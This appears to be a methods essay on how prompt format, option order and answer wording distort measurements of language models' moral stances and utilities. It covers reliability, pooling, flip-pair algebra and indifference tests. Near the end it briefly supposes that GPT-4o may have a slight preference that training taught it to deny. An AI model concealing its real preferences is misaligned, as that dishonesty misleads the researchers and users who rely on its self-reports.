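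Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for parallel forms, which measure the same thing equally well. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) shows that long tests follow it under weaker conditions, if the items are random draws from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. Prompt variants seldom meet those conditions, since researchers write them by hand, often from the same template.

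When the errors share a cause, the formula can count bias as signal. Suppose a model always picks the top option. A researcher writes ten paraphrases of each dilemma but keeps the options in the same order, with the rule-following action on top in some dilemmas and at the bottom in others. The model gives the same answer to all ten paraphrases of each dilemma, so the reliability is 1, even though the scores depend only on where the researcher put the options.

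Reliability is different from *validity*, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A bias that adds 0.10 to every question doesn't affect reliability, because the differences between questions stay the same. A bias that varies between questions but is constant across forms inflates reliability.

The same thing happens when researchers use questionnaires to compare models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. The personality test included statements such as "I worry about things" and reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. People mostly answered this way, but models that rated one kind of statement highly tended to rate the other highly too.

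Meyer and colleagues estimated that a general pull toward one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Across 29 instruments, the balance between regular and reversed items almost entirely predicted how reliable an instrument appeared to be. On an anxiety questionnaire, a model that agrees with everything looks consistently anxious if all the statements point the same way, but contradicts itself if half are reversed. These were not moral tests, and 46 of the 56 models were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters. The proprietary models had less of this bias, though still more than the average person.

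Checking whether a questionnaire is valid requires evidence from outside it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior, and found weak or even negative correlations. Adding more forms of the same test would not fix such a mismatch if its cause is common to all the forms.

### Splitting the variance among questions, forms and repeats

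Reliability treats all error as one quantity. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates a separate variance for each source of variation and then predicts how precise a different design would be. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapted it to language models. For a survey that puts $N$ moral questions to one model in $k$ forms with $m$ repeats, a simplified version gives the variance of the overall average as

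$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{QF}^2}{Nk} + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{Nkm}.$$

The term $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance between questions. A form that makes the model more cautious on every question contributes to $\sigma_F^2$, while a form that makes it more cautious on some questions and bolder on others contributes to $\sigma_{QF}^2$. The last term is sampling noise.

A survey the size of the MoralChoice dilemmas would have 680 questions, each asked ten times in each of six forms. If the standard deviations were 0.3 for questions, 0.1 for forms, 0.2 for their interaction and 0.4 for noise (all invented figures), the standard error of the overall average would be 0.043. The six forms' general tendencies would account for 92% of the squared standard error. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the standard error only to 0.042, but doubling the number of forms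 would reduce it to 0.031. A researcher who calculated the standard error from the spread between questions alone would get 0.012.

Underestimates like this become more harmful as the data grow. Messing had language models judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and calculated each 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The extra comparisons had narrowed each interval around the average for its own judge and prompt, instead of the average over all of them.

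The results also depend on which prompts a researcher accepts as equivalent. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing found that differences in wording among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. This analysis excluded a fifth prompt, which produced many cut-off replies because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

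Messing therefore counts prompts as variants of one another only if they have the same task, content and answer format. By that standard, the three MoralChoice templates are not variants of one another, because each requires a different kind of reply. The two option orders within a template would still count as variants.

Li and Ni use a related rule, averaging over a factor only if its settings are interchangeable and the reported result does not specify one of them. Otherwise they report each setting separately. On a science test, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni recommend reporting settings separately in doubtful cases, because if the settings agree, the only loss is some statistical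 power. A moral survey could follow the same rule by reporting the yes/no score and the A/B score side by side.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

So far the errors have been amounts added to a probability. That cannot be exactly right, since a stance of 0.9 has no room for an error of +0.2. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no maximum. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$, about 1.4 at 0.8 and about 6.9 at 0.999.

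*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two ways of combining forecasts. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. Scherrer and colleagues' formula uses linear pooling.

The choice can reverse the pooled verdict. Suppose that three forms of the nurse question give "report" probabilities of 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.47, which leans toward silence, as do two of the three forms. The average of their log-odds is

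$$\frac{6.91 - 1.39 - 1.39}{3} = 1.38,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.80 and a clear verdict for reporting. One very confident form has outweighed two moderately confident ones.

Logarithmic pooling is therefore sensitive to differences that are hard to measure. If the 0.999 were 0.99, the average probability would barely change, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.80 to 0.65. If it were 0.9, the logarithmic pool would be 0.45 and would favor silence too. A researcher who can only count answers would need more than a few repeats to tell these cases apart. If all 20 answers are "report", the observed share is 1 and its log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to adjust the share before averaging.

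The better scale depends on what the pooled score is for. The average probability is the right summary of how the model answers a randomly chosen form of the prompt, but it is the right estimate of the model's stance only if the errors cancel on the probability scale.

Position bias plausibly acts on the log-odds instead. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential function. The difference between the raw scores of "A" and "B" is their log-odds, so a constant pull toward "A" would shift the log-odds by a constant amount. If the model's stance is a 0.80 probability of "report" and the pull is 2 units of log-odds, a flip pair gives 0.97 with "report" at A and 0.35 with it at B. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability recovers 0.80 exactly, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.66, so in this case even a perfectly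 balanced linear pool understates how strongly the model leans.

Real biases may not be so regular. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows when different rules for combining two probability reports are exact. Averaging the log-odds is exact when, for example, both reports repeat the same evidence. A model's answers to two forms of one question might meet that condition, since both draw on the same knowledge, but not if one form distorts the answer more than the other.

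The choice of average makes little difference in the original nurse example, where the four forms have an average probability of 0.65 and a logarithmic pool of 0.69. It matters mainly when some forms produce probabilities close to 0 or 1. In that case, a researcher who has the probabilities can report both averages and check whether they fall on the same side of 0.5.

### A case with two forms

In their Norwegian study, Andersen and Dichas tested six open models on only two prompt forms, a normal and a reversed rating scale, and averaged the ratings because they could not tell which scale was more accurate. They calculated each rating from the probabilities of the six digits, so there was no sampling noise to remove by repeating the prompts.

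They compared the models with 1,282 Norwegian respondents by calculating the squared Mahalanobis distance between a model's five moral scores and the human average. This measure gives less weight to gaps in directions where people vary widely. A distance of 0 would be an exact match.

| Model | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
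| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 |

Reversing the digits roughly halved both distances. This was a larger effect than that of the instruction to answer as a typical Norwegian, the study's most successful way of making models more humanlike. That instruction reduced the averaged distance by 1.60 for Gemma and 3.89 for Qwen3-14B, while reversing the digits reduced the distance by 2.62 and 4.56.

The other four models have no averaged score. NorMistral-7B, NorMistral-11B and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed the attention check, two control items with obvious answers. Qwen3-8B passed it on the normal scale but not on the reversed one, so Andersen and Dichas reported only its normal-scale distance of 11.59.

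The exclusions matter because the three models that failed outright scored close to the human average by giving much the same answer to every item. Averaging the two scales would not have exposed this. A model that always outputs 5 scores 5 on the normal scale and, after conversion, 2 on the reversed one. Its average is 3.5 on every item, which looks like a moderate moral profile.

Even for the two models that passed, the average removes the bias only if the digits shift the rating by equal amounts in opposite directions on the two scales. Suppose a model's undistorted rating is 4.0, but it gives 5.0 on the normal scale and 3.6 on the reversed one. The average is 4.3, which is still 0.3 too high. Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that they assumed a symmetric bias and that their averages have no error bars.

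The average of two prompt forms is never further from the truth than the worse form. It is closer than both only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the size of the smaller. If both directions of the rating scale push a rating the same way by different amounts, the one that pushes it less is more accurate than the average, but a researcher would need outside evidence to know which one that is.

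## Can balanced questions separate a model's stance from the pull of the answer format?

Researchers can try to cancel out the errors caused by a yes/no format by reversing the question, so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used reversed questions to compare models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

The first study that Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference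 for inaction) than people did.

The second study, with 474 people, added logically equivalent rewordings that reversed the meaning of "yes". Most of the models leaned toward "no" in both versions, so their advice depended on which version they saw. The third study, with 491 people, found the same in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The average gap between "yes" and "no" in these dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" is contradictory.

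Omission bias, a preference for inaction, is easy to confuse with a bias toward "no", because "no" usually means doing nothing. A preference for inaction could be part of a model's moral view, since many people hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but a preference for the word "no" could not. Asking the question both ways, so that "no" means doing nothing in one version and acting in the other, separates the two biases.

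The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training is therefore a likely cause, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

### The algebra of a flip pair

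Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you approve of reporting the error?" and "Do you oppose reporting the error?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses reporting when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ the probability that it endorses reporting when "no" does. The pair then gives two numbers:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance score $z$ runs from −1 (always against reporting) to +1 (always for it). It is the pooled score on a different scale, since the average of $p_+$ and $p_-$ is $(1+z)/2$. The bias $b$ is positive when the model leans toward "yes" and negative when it leans toward "no".

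If $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.3$, then $z = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$. The pooled score is 0.6, a slight lean toward reporting. The model answers "yes" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 70%, or 80% overall.

A pull that adds 0.3 to the probability of "yes" in both questions raises $p_+$ by 0.3 and lowers $p_-$ by 0.3, so it cancels out of $z$. But a strong pull leaves little room for a stance to show. Because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1,

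$$|z| + |b| \le 1.$$

With a bias of −0.9, the stance score cannot be further than 0.1 from zero, whatever the model would have answered without the bias.

The same algebra can change how we read published data. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, in one version whether they agreed with a statement and in another whether they disagreed. Braun concluded that, in English, the models leaned toward "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. Treating the two versions as flip pairs instead gives a lean toward "yes" for four of the five models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered "yes" to 2,279 of the 3,394 "agree" questions and to 2,004 of the matching "disagree" questions, so $p_+$ is 0.67, $p_-$ is 0.41 and $b$ is +0.26. The bias is between +0.20 and +0.30 for the four models and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

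Braun compared how many times each model answered "no" with how many times it chose the second option of a neutral question, such as "Valid" or "Void". But in the "disagree" version, "no" corresponds to the first option, so the two counts do not measure the same judgment.

### Separating the word from its place

A flip pair can show that a model leans toward "no", but not why. The model may favor the word itself, the option listed second (as "no" usually is in "Answer yes or no"), or rejecting whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang separated these causes with a larger set of balanced questions. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, all but one taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Some models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million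 trials.

The first step is to ask the model both "approve" and "oppose" questions, each once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". The average of $b$ over the two orders is the pull of the word, and half the difference between them is the pull of the position. A negative word pull favors "no", and a negative position pull favors whichever answer comes second. The "no or yes" column below is calculated from the other figures.

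| Model | $b$ with "yes or no" | $b$ with "no or yes" | Word pull | Position pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

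Haiku 4.5 is biased toward answering "no" and toward whichever answer is listed second. When the options are written as "no or yes", these two biases nearly cancel, so a researcher who used only that order would find almost no bias.

Sonnet 4.5's word pull of −0.70 means it answered "yes" about 15% of the time when both the question and the order were balanced. The exact size of the pull is uncertain because the model often ignored the requested format, so only 43% of its sets of four matched answers were complete. It gave a readable answer to 98.5% of the "oppose" questions with "yes" printed first, but to only 56% of those with "no" first.

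Some of these "no" answers could be legitimate, because a person who is neutral about reporting the error neither approves of it nor opposes it and can answer "no" to both questions. But neutrality does not seem to explain the large pulls. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were close to evenly balanced on nearly all the dilemmas, yet the word pull was −0.70 for one model and +0.01 for the other.

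### A pull toward affirming

With yes/no answers, a pull toward the word "yes" looks the same as a pull toward affirming whatever the question proposes. The second step of the design separates the two by having the model answer with letters. In one prompt, "A" means yes and "B" means no, and another reverses the letters. Combining the two letter assignments with the two question directions and the two printed orders gives eight prompts, in which each letter, position and meaning appears equally often with the others.

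Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias in the yes/no flip pairs, so it would look unbiased in a simple balanced test. But when the answers were labeled with letters, it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative answer, so it affirmed about 71% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. The pull was +0.38 with the labels 1 and 2, and +0.39 with plus and minus signs. Claude Sonnet 5, which leaned only slightly toward "yes" in the flip pairs, had a pull of +0.26 with letters.

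Suppose Luna's answers to the letter questions on a dilemma showed no lean when averaged over both directions. With the pull of +0.42, it would endorse an act with probability 0.71 when asked whether it approved and 0.29 when asked whether it opposed, for an average of 0.50. Balancing the direction therefore protects the pooled score even from a bias the researcher has not identified, as long as the bias is about equally strong in both directions.

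Haonan Huang describes the near-zero yes/no result as concealing the pull toward affirming. That would require Luna to have an opposite pull of similar size toward the word "no", and the evidence for one is weak. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, the pull toward affirming was +0.36, but Luna had almost no preference between the words themselves. Some of the pull may come from the instruction to translate a judgment into an arbitrary label.

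The wording of the reversal matters too. The approve/oppose pairs change a single verb, whereas Cheung and colleagues rewrote the question to ask about the opposite course of action, such as staying instead of leaving. Haonan Huang repeated the tests on three models with reversals like Cheung's. Luna's affirmative pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, while a pull of −0.29 toward "no" appeared in its yes/no answers. In the usual order, Haiku 4.5's bias toward "no" grew from −0.74 to −0.94, and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.91 to −0.96.

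This also counts against reading a double "no" as neutrality. A person can neither approve nor oppose, but must either leave or stay. If neutrality were the cause, the bias should have shrunk when the questions changed to actions. Instead it grew, which left even less room for a stance to show in the flip pairs, at most 0.06 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.04 for Sonnet 4.5 on average.

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's affirmative pull fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Its yes/no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, however, so a researcher who measured only the flip pairs would have missed the improvement. Asking for reasoning did not always produce it, and at the low-effort setting Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls.

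### A rating scale without yes or no

To test whether the balanced answers reflect a model's stance, a researcher needs a separate measure of stance that uses a different answer format. Haonan Huang used ratings, asking in one prompt how morally acceptable a course of action was and in another how acceptable its alternative was. The graded stance, $\theta$, is the difference between the two ratings divided by the length of the scale. If a model rates sacrificing one person to save several at 7 out of 10 and refusing at 4, then $\theta = +0.3$. The stance is positive when the model favors the course with the better balance of benefits and harms, and negative when it favors following the moral rule.

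The ratings came from 24 kinds of prompt, which combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three moral terms ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), two directions of the scale and the two courses of action. With sampling noise subtracted, the form spread was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, on a scale from −1 to +1. Stances differed much more between dilemmas, with the lowest and highest at least 1.35 apart in every configuration.

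Even with a form spread this small, the sign of the model's stance is clear on some dilemmas but not others. Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had a stance of −0.84 on a Robin Hood dilemma, with a form spread of 0.12, so almost any of the wordings would give the same sign. On one dilemma about medicine, its stance was −0.11 with a spread of 0.16, so some wordings would give a negative stance and others a positive one.

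More repeats would not have helped much, because sampling noise made up only about 10% of the variation in ratings between forms in the median configuration. Of the rest, the largest share, 45%, came from the choice among "acceptable", "right" and "should". Himmelreich's trolley results suggested that changing such a term can change the moral question, so some of the variation between forms may reflect real distinctions. The choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale accounted for only 2% to 3%.

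The rating scale also shows how much of a model's stance a biased answer format can hide. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning rated the dilemmas from −0.95 to +0.67. But its bias in ordinary yes/no questions averaged −0.91, so the pooled scores from those flip pairs were, on average, within 0.05 of one half. Although correctly balanced, these scores would suggest that the model hardly leaned either way on the dilemmas.

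### Susceptibility and decisiveness

Like a flip rate, the size of a measured bias depends partly on the dilemmas, because a small push moves a close verdict more than a settled one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* models this with two parameters:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}.$$

The *susceptibility* $m$ measures the format's push in the units of the graded stance. The parameter $s$ describes *decisiveness*. When $s$ is small, a slight lean in the ratings produces a nearly certain answer. The invented cases below all have $m = 0.2$.

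| Graded stance $\theta$ | $s$ | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Stance score $z$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The measured bias ranges from 0.04 to 0.30 even though the push from the answer format stays the same. A model can therefore appear unbiased because the researcher chose easy dilemmas, or because the model's answers almost always follow even a slight preference.

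Under this formula, balancing always recovers the direction of the stance. The score $z$ is positive when $p_+ > 1 - p_-$, which holds when $\theta + m > m - \theta$, that is, when $\theta$ is positive. Balancing does not recover the size of the stance, because a large push shrinks $z$ toward zero. Averaging the log-odds instead would give $\theta/s$ exactly. Both results depend on the push being equally strong in both directions, which the fit assumes.

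The measured word and position biases were close to zero in three cases, but the fits suggest different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near an even balance on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a push from the word should have shown up, but its estimated susceptibility was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was near an even balance on only three dilemmas, so a push had little chance to appear, and the fit attributes its small bias to word and position effects in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive ($s$ about 0.03) that its susceptibility is hard to estimate.

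Even in the first case, the interval does not rule out a modest push, and GPT-5.4 mini had an affirmative pull of +0.22 when it answered in letters. The fitted values did come close to predicting Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas, but not its biases on individual dilemmas.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

The remaining test removes the answer code. A typical prompt included the words "You must decide" and asked the model to state a single course of action in its own words, without yes, no or a letter. A judge model then read the reply and recorded which course the model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither. Haonan Huang used two judges from different model families, in case one systematically misread the replies.

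The two judges read 23,035 replies from 21 of the configurations, and both recorded a definite choice for 97.5% of them. They never recorded opposite choices for the same reply and disagreed only about whether a reply had made a choice. Changing the order or names of the judges' answer options did not flip any definite choice. Transcription therefore seems to add very little error.

The high rate of commitment is less informative because the prompt required a decision. When Huang, Lu and Cai asked for a free sentence without that pressure, about 15% of the replies took no side. Asking for free text can avoid the pull of a letter or a word, but the prompt can still force a choice.

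Haonan Huang correlated the free-text decisions with the ratings across dilemmas within each configuration, and the two agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.87. The balanced binary answers agreed with the free-text decisions equally well. The dilemmas thus came out in a similar order under three quite different answer formats, which would be unlikely if each set of answers mainly reflected its format.

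However, the measures can correlate without agreeing on the verdict. If the free-text decisions favored the rule more strongly than the ratings did on every dilemma, the correlation could still be high even though many verdicts were reversed. Correlation also hides how much a strong bias flattens the scores, because scores squeezed into a narrow band around zero can keep their order.

The match between a model's free-text decisions and its own ratings doesn't show that the measures capture something particular to that model. Most models ranked the dilemmas similarly. When Haonan Huang compared the ratings of different configurations, the median squared correlation was 0.70 (a correlation of about 0.84). Some of those pairs were the same model at different reasoning settings, which raises the figure. Still, a model's decisions matched its own ratings only slightly better than two configurations'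 ratings typically matched each other. Much of the agreement could come from most models ranking the sacrifices similarly by how easy they are to justify. A stricter test would check whether a model's decisions fit its own ratings better than they fit another model's ratings.

Gemini 3 Flash provides some evidence of this kind. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67, and it was similarly unusual on several other dilemmas about sacrificing people. It gave high ratings when high meant acceptable and low ratings when low meant acceptable, so a preference for high or low numbers doesn't explain its stance. Its explanations gave great weight to the number of lives saved, and its free-text decisions also chose the sacrifice. Several formats agree on a position that most other models reject, so a shared ordering cannot explain the agreement. The check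 covered only about 20 responses on the three most unusual dilemmas.

### How far the result extends

The experiment varied the questions but kept the text of each story fixed, so its form spread leaves out the effect of retelling the events, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied. The dilemmas had appeared in published studies, and the models may have seen them in training. Agreement between formats could be higher on familiar cases, where a model may have learned a standard answer, than on a new problem that a user describes.

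The number of trials overstates how many distinct moral cases they cover. The main analysis used 18 dilemmas, excluding two about a vet that several models refused to answer. Some of the 18 are versions of the same story, one in which the agent must act and one in which the agent must refrain. They come from only 12 source dilemmas, so they are not all independent.

In simulations, the study's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average, and only 63% in the worst case. The intervals are therefore too narrow to be relied on for small biases, such as a word pull of −0.03 or +0.03. The large biases are safe from this problem because they are several times their margins of error.

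Removing the format's pull also doesn't determine which reasoning setting gives the model's stance. For the Claude models, turning reasoning on or up changed the average graded stance by at most 0.04. For GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, going from no reasoning to high effort moved it by about 0.19 toward the cost-benefit course. On two versions of a dilemma about medicine, GPT-5.4 mini went from about −0.3, which favors following the rule, to about +0.7, which favors breaking it. That change is several times its form spread, and both figures are averages over the same balanced set of ratings.

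## Does an average near one half mean the model is indifferent?

Several patterns of answers can produce a pooled score of 0.5, so the score alone doesn't show that a model has no preference. The table gives the probability that each of three invented models answers "report" to the nurse question, for two wordings and both option orders.

| Model | Wording 1, "report" at A | Wording 1, "report" at B | Wording 2, "report" at A | Wording 2, "report" at B |
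|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depends on the wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models average 0.5. A fourth model would answer that the options are tied if the question allowed it. Its answers to a forced choice could look like the first model's or the second's.

The entropy breakdown that Scherrer and colleagues used would identify the first model, but it would not separate the second from the third, since both answer every form with certainty. Calling the third model indifferent would be wrong, because it gives a firm verdict every time. The second model is harder to interpret. Always picking A could be a bias that overrides a preference, or a default when the model has no preference.

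### From pairwise choices to utilities

The main argument that a model with an average near one half is indifferent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The prompt asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B". In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they pooled the answers from both orders of each pair.

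They then looked for a *fitted utility* for each outcome, a number chosen so that the differences between outcomes reproduce the model's choices. Their method treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as a random quantity with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

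where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5 and $x$ has a mean 1 unit higher, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. A probability of exactly 0.5 requires equal means. If a model always picks A for some pair, the pooled score is 0.5 and the fit pulls the two utilities together, just as it would for a model that answered at random.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is more than is practical to ask about, so the procedure picks new pairs of outcomes that have close estimated utilities and have had few comparisons so far. This concentrates the questions on close calls, where a bias toward one answer letter has the most effect.

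### The argument that "always A" means a tie

Mazeika and colleagues found that even the best models of the time sometimes chose the same letter after the two options were swapped. On pairs without a confident choice, each model consistently leaned toward one letter, with GPT-4o often favoring A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoring B. They suggest that this is a learned way to express indifference, much as a person who doesn't mind either option might always say "the first one".

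In their clearest example, GPT-4o chose between money and a car. When the amount was $3,000, it picked whichever option was labeled A. It always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The label seems to determine the choice only when the two options are worth about the same.

They also tested the idea on *held-out choices*, which were not used to fit the utilities. Across many models, the utilities predicted these choices markedly better when the researchers averaged over both orders. Averaging turns "always A" into an even split, so they took the improvement as strong evidence that "always A" means indifference.

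The improvement is good evidence for averaging, but it does not establish indifference. Suppose a model picks the same outcome in both orders for 70 of 100 pairs, and picks option A in both orders for the other 30. If the researcher asks about each pair in one randomly chosen order, the outcomes picked for those 30 depend only on the order chosen. No set of utilities can predict more than half of them on average, so the best possible accuracy is 85%. Averaging over both orders replaces the 30 arbitrary answers with ties and removes that limit, whether the model was indifferent about those pairs or had small preferences hidden by a stronger pull toward A.

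The car example has the same ambiguity. GPT-4o might value the car at exactly $3,000, or at $4,000 with a pull toward A that outweighs the difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated on choices between options of similar utility. This fits both explanations, because a tie-breaking rule operates only at ties and a constant pull changes the choice only when the gap in utility is small.

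Testing more closely spaced prices would help show whether the model is indifferent. On the usual definition, a model that is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and also between the car and $4,000, must be indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000. A sensible model would prefer $4,000, so at most one price can be an exact tie. The three prices in the example show only that the "always A" range includes $3,000 and lies somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. A very narrow range would support the indifference reading, while a wide one would suggest a pull toward A or a *preferential gap*, in which an agent ranks neither option above the other and a small improvement to one does not make the agent prefer it.

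### Do the utilities survive a change of framing?

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same utilities when superficial features of the prompt changed. They replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and changed "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" They also tried seven languages, typing errors, and long passages of unrelated code. The correlations between the sets of utilities were high, and far above those for randomly generated utilities.

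This correlation is evidence that the choices aren't arbitrary, but we can learn little from it about close pairs. The outcomes include an asteroid impact and a gift of $10, so any two framings that give the extremes roughly the same utilities will correlate well. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each framing adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every utility. Two framings will then correlate at 0.96, yet a single framing will reverse the order of two outcomes 0.2 apart about 32% of the time. Pooled scores near 0.5 come from close pairs like these.

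One of the two main objections readers raised online was that the order in which the outcomes were printed often influenced an answer more than the outcomes themselves did, so the preferences must be weak at best and perhaps an artifact of other habits. The researchers responded by adding the analysis of indifference to the paper. Another reader defended them by arguing that order is one of many sources of variation that the fitted variances already absorb. That defense does not depend on any claim about indifference, but it also gives no reason to read a score of 0.5 as a tie.

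The other objection was to the wording of the question. A prompt might ask whether the model prefers that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims are saved from a terminal illness. A model could read these as two pieces of news, without assuming that saving one group means losing the other. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with each option stating that the other group would die. In the original experiment, the utilities equated one atheist life with 5.9 Christian lives and one Japanese life with 6.2 American lives. In the rerun, these numbers fell to 1.4 and 1.7.

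The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies. Spelling out the deaths changes those states, so the utilities need not match. The author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first also brought the ratios much closer to 1. The author still thinks they can have meaningful utilities that depend on how much they reason. But if one framing gives a clear lean and another gives nearly equal values, a score near 0.5 describes the model's response to a particular framing, and any claim of indifference has to name it.

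### What happens when a tie is allowed

The most direct test of indifference is to let the model say that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this for a widely noticed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by country. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each, at a temperature of 1.

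On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale without a middle, the scores differed, producing a ranking of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that a ranking like this is largely a product of the forced choice. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so they did not recalculate the original exchange rates. They did reproduce the general finding of unequal values, and it disappeared when GPT-4o could choose "No preference".

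Their result also casts doubt on the idea that models express indifference through position. GPT-4o declared a tie whenever it could. If its forced answers had followed a fixed rule such as "always A", averaging over the two directions would have given every country about 0.5 on the four-point scale too. The ranking suggests that the forced answers also depended on the countries, although with 60 ratings per country, chance could explain small differences.

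GPT-4o may have treated the lives as equal and fallen back on weak associations with country names when it had to choose, or it may have had a slight preference that its training taught it to deny. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that a model might deny such a preference if asked outright. A control question would help to show how much the neutral answers mean. If GPT-4o also chose "No preference" between saving one person and saving ten, it would be using the middle option to avoid the topic. Without such a control, the 100% figure shows only that GPT-4o avoids ranking nationalities when it can, not that it is indifferent.

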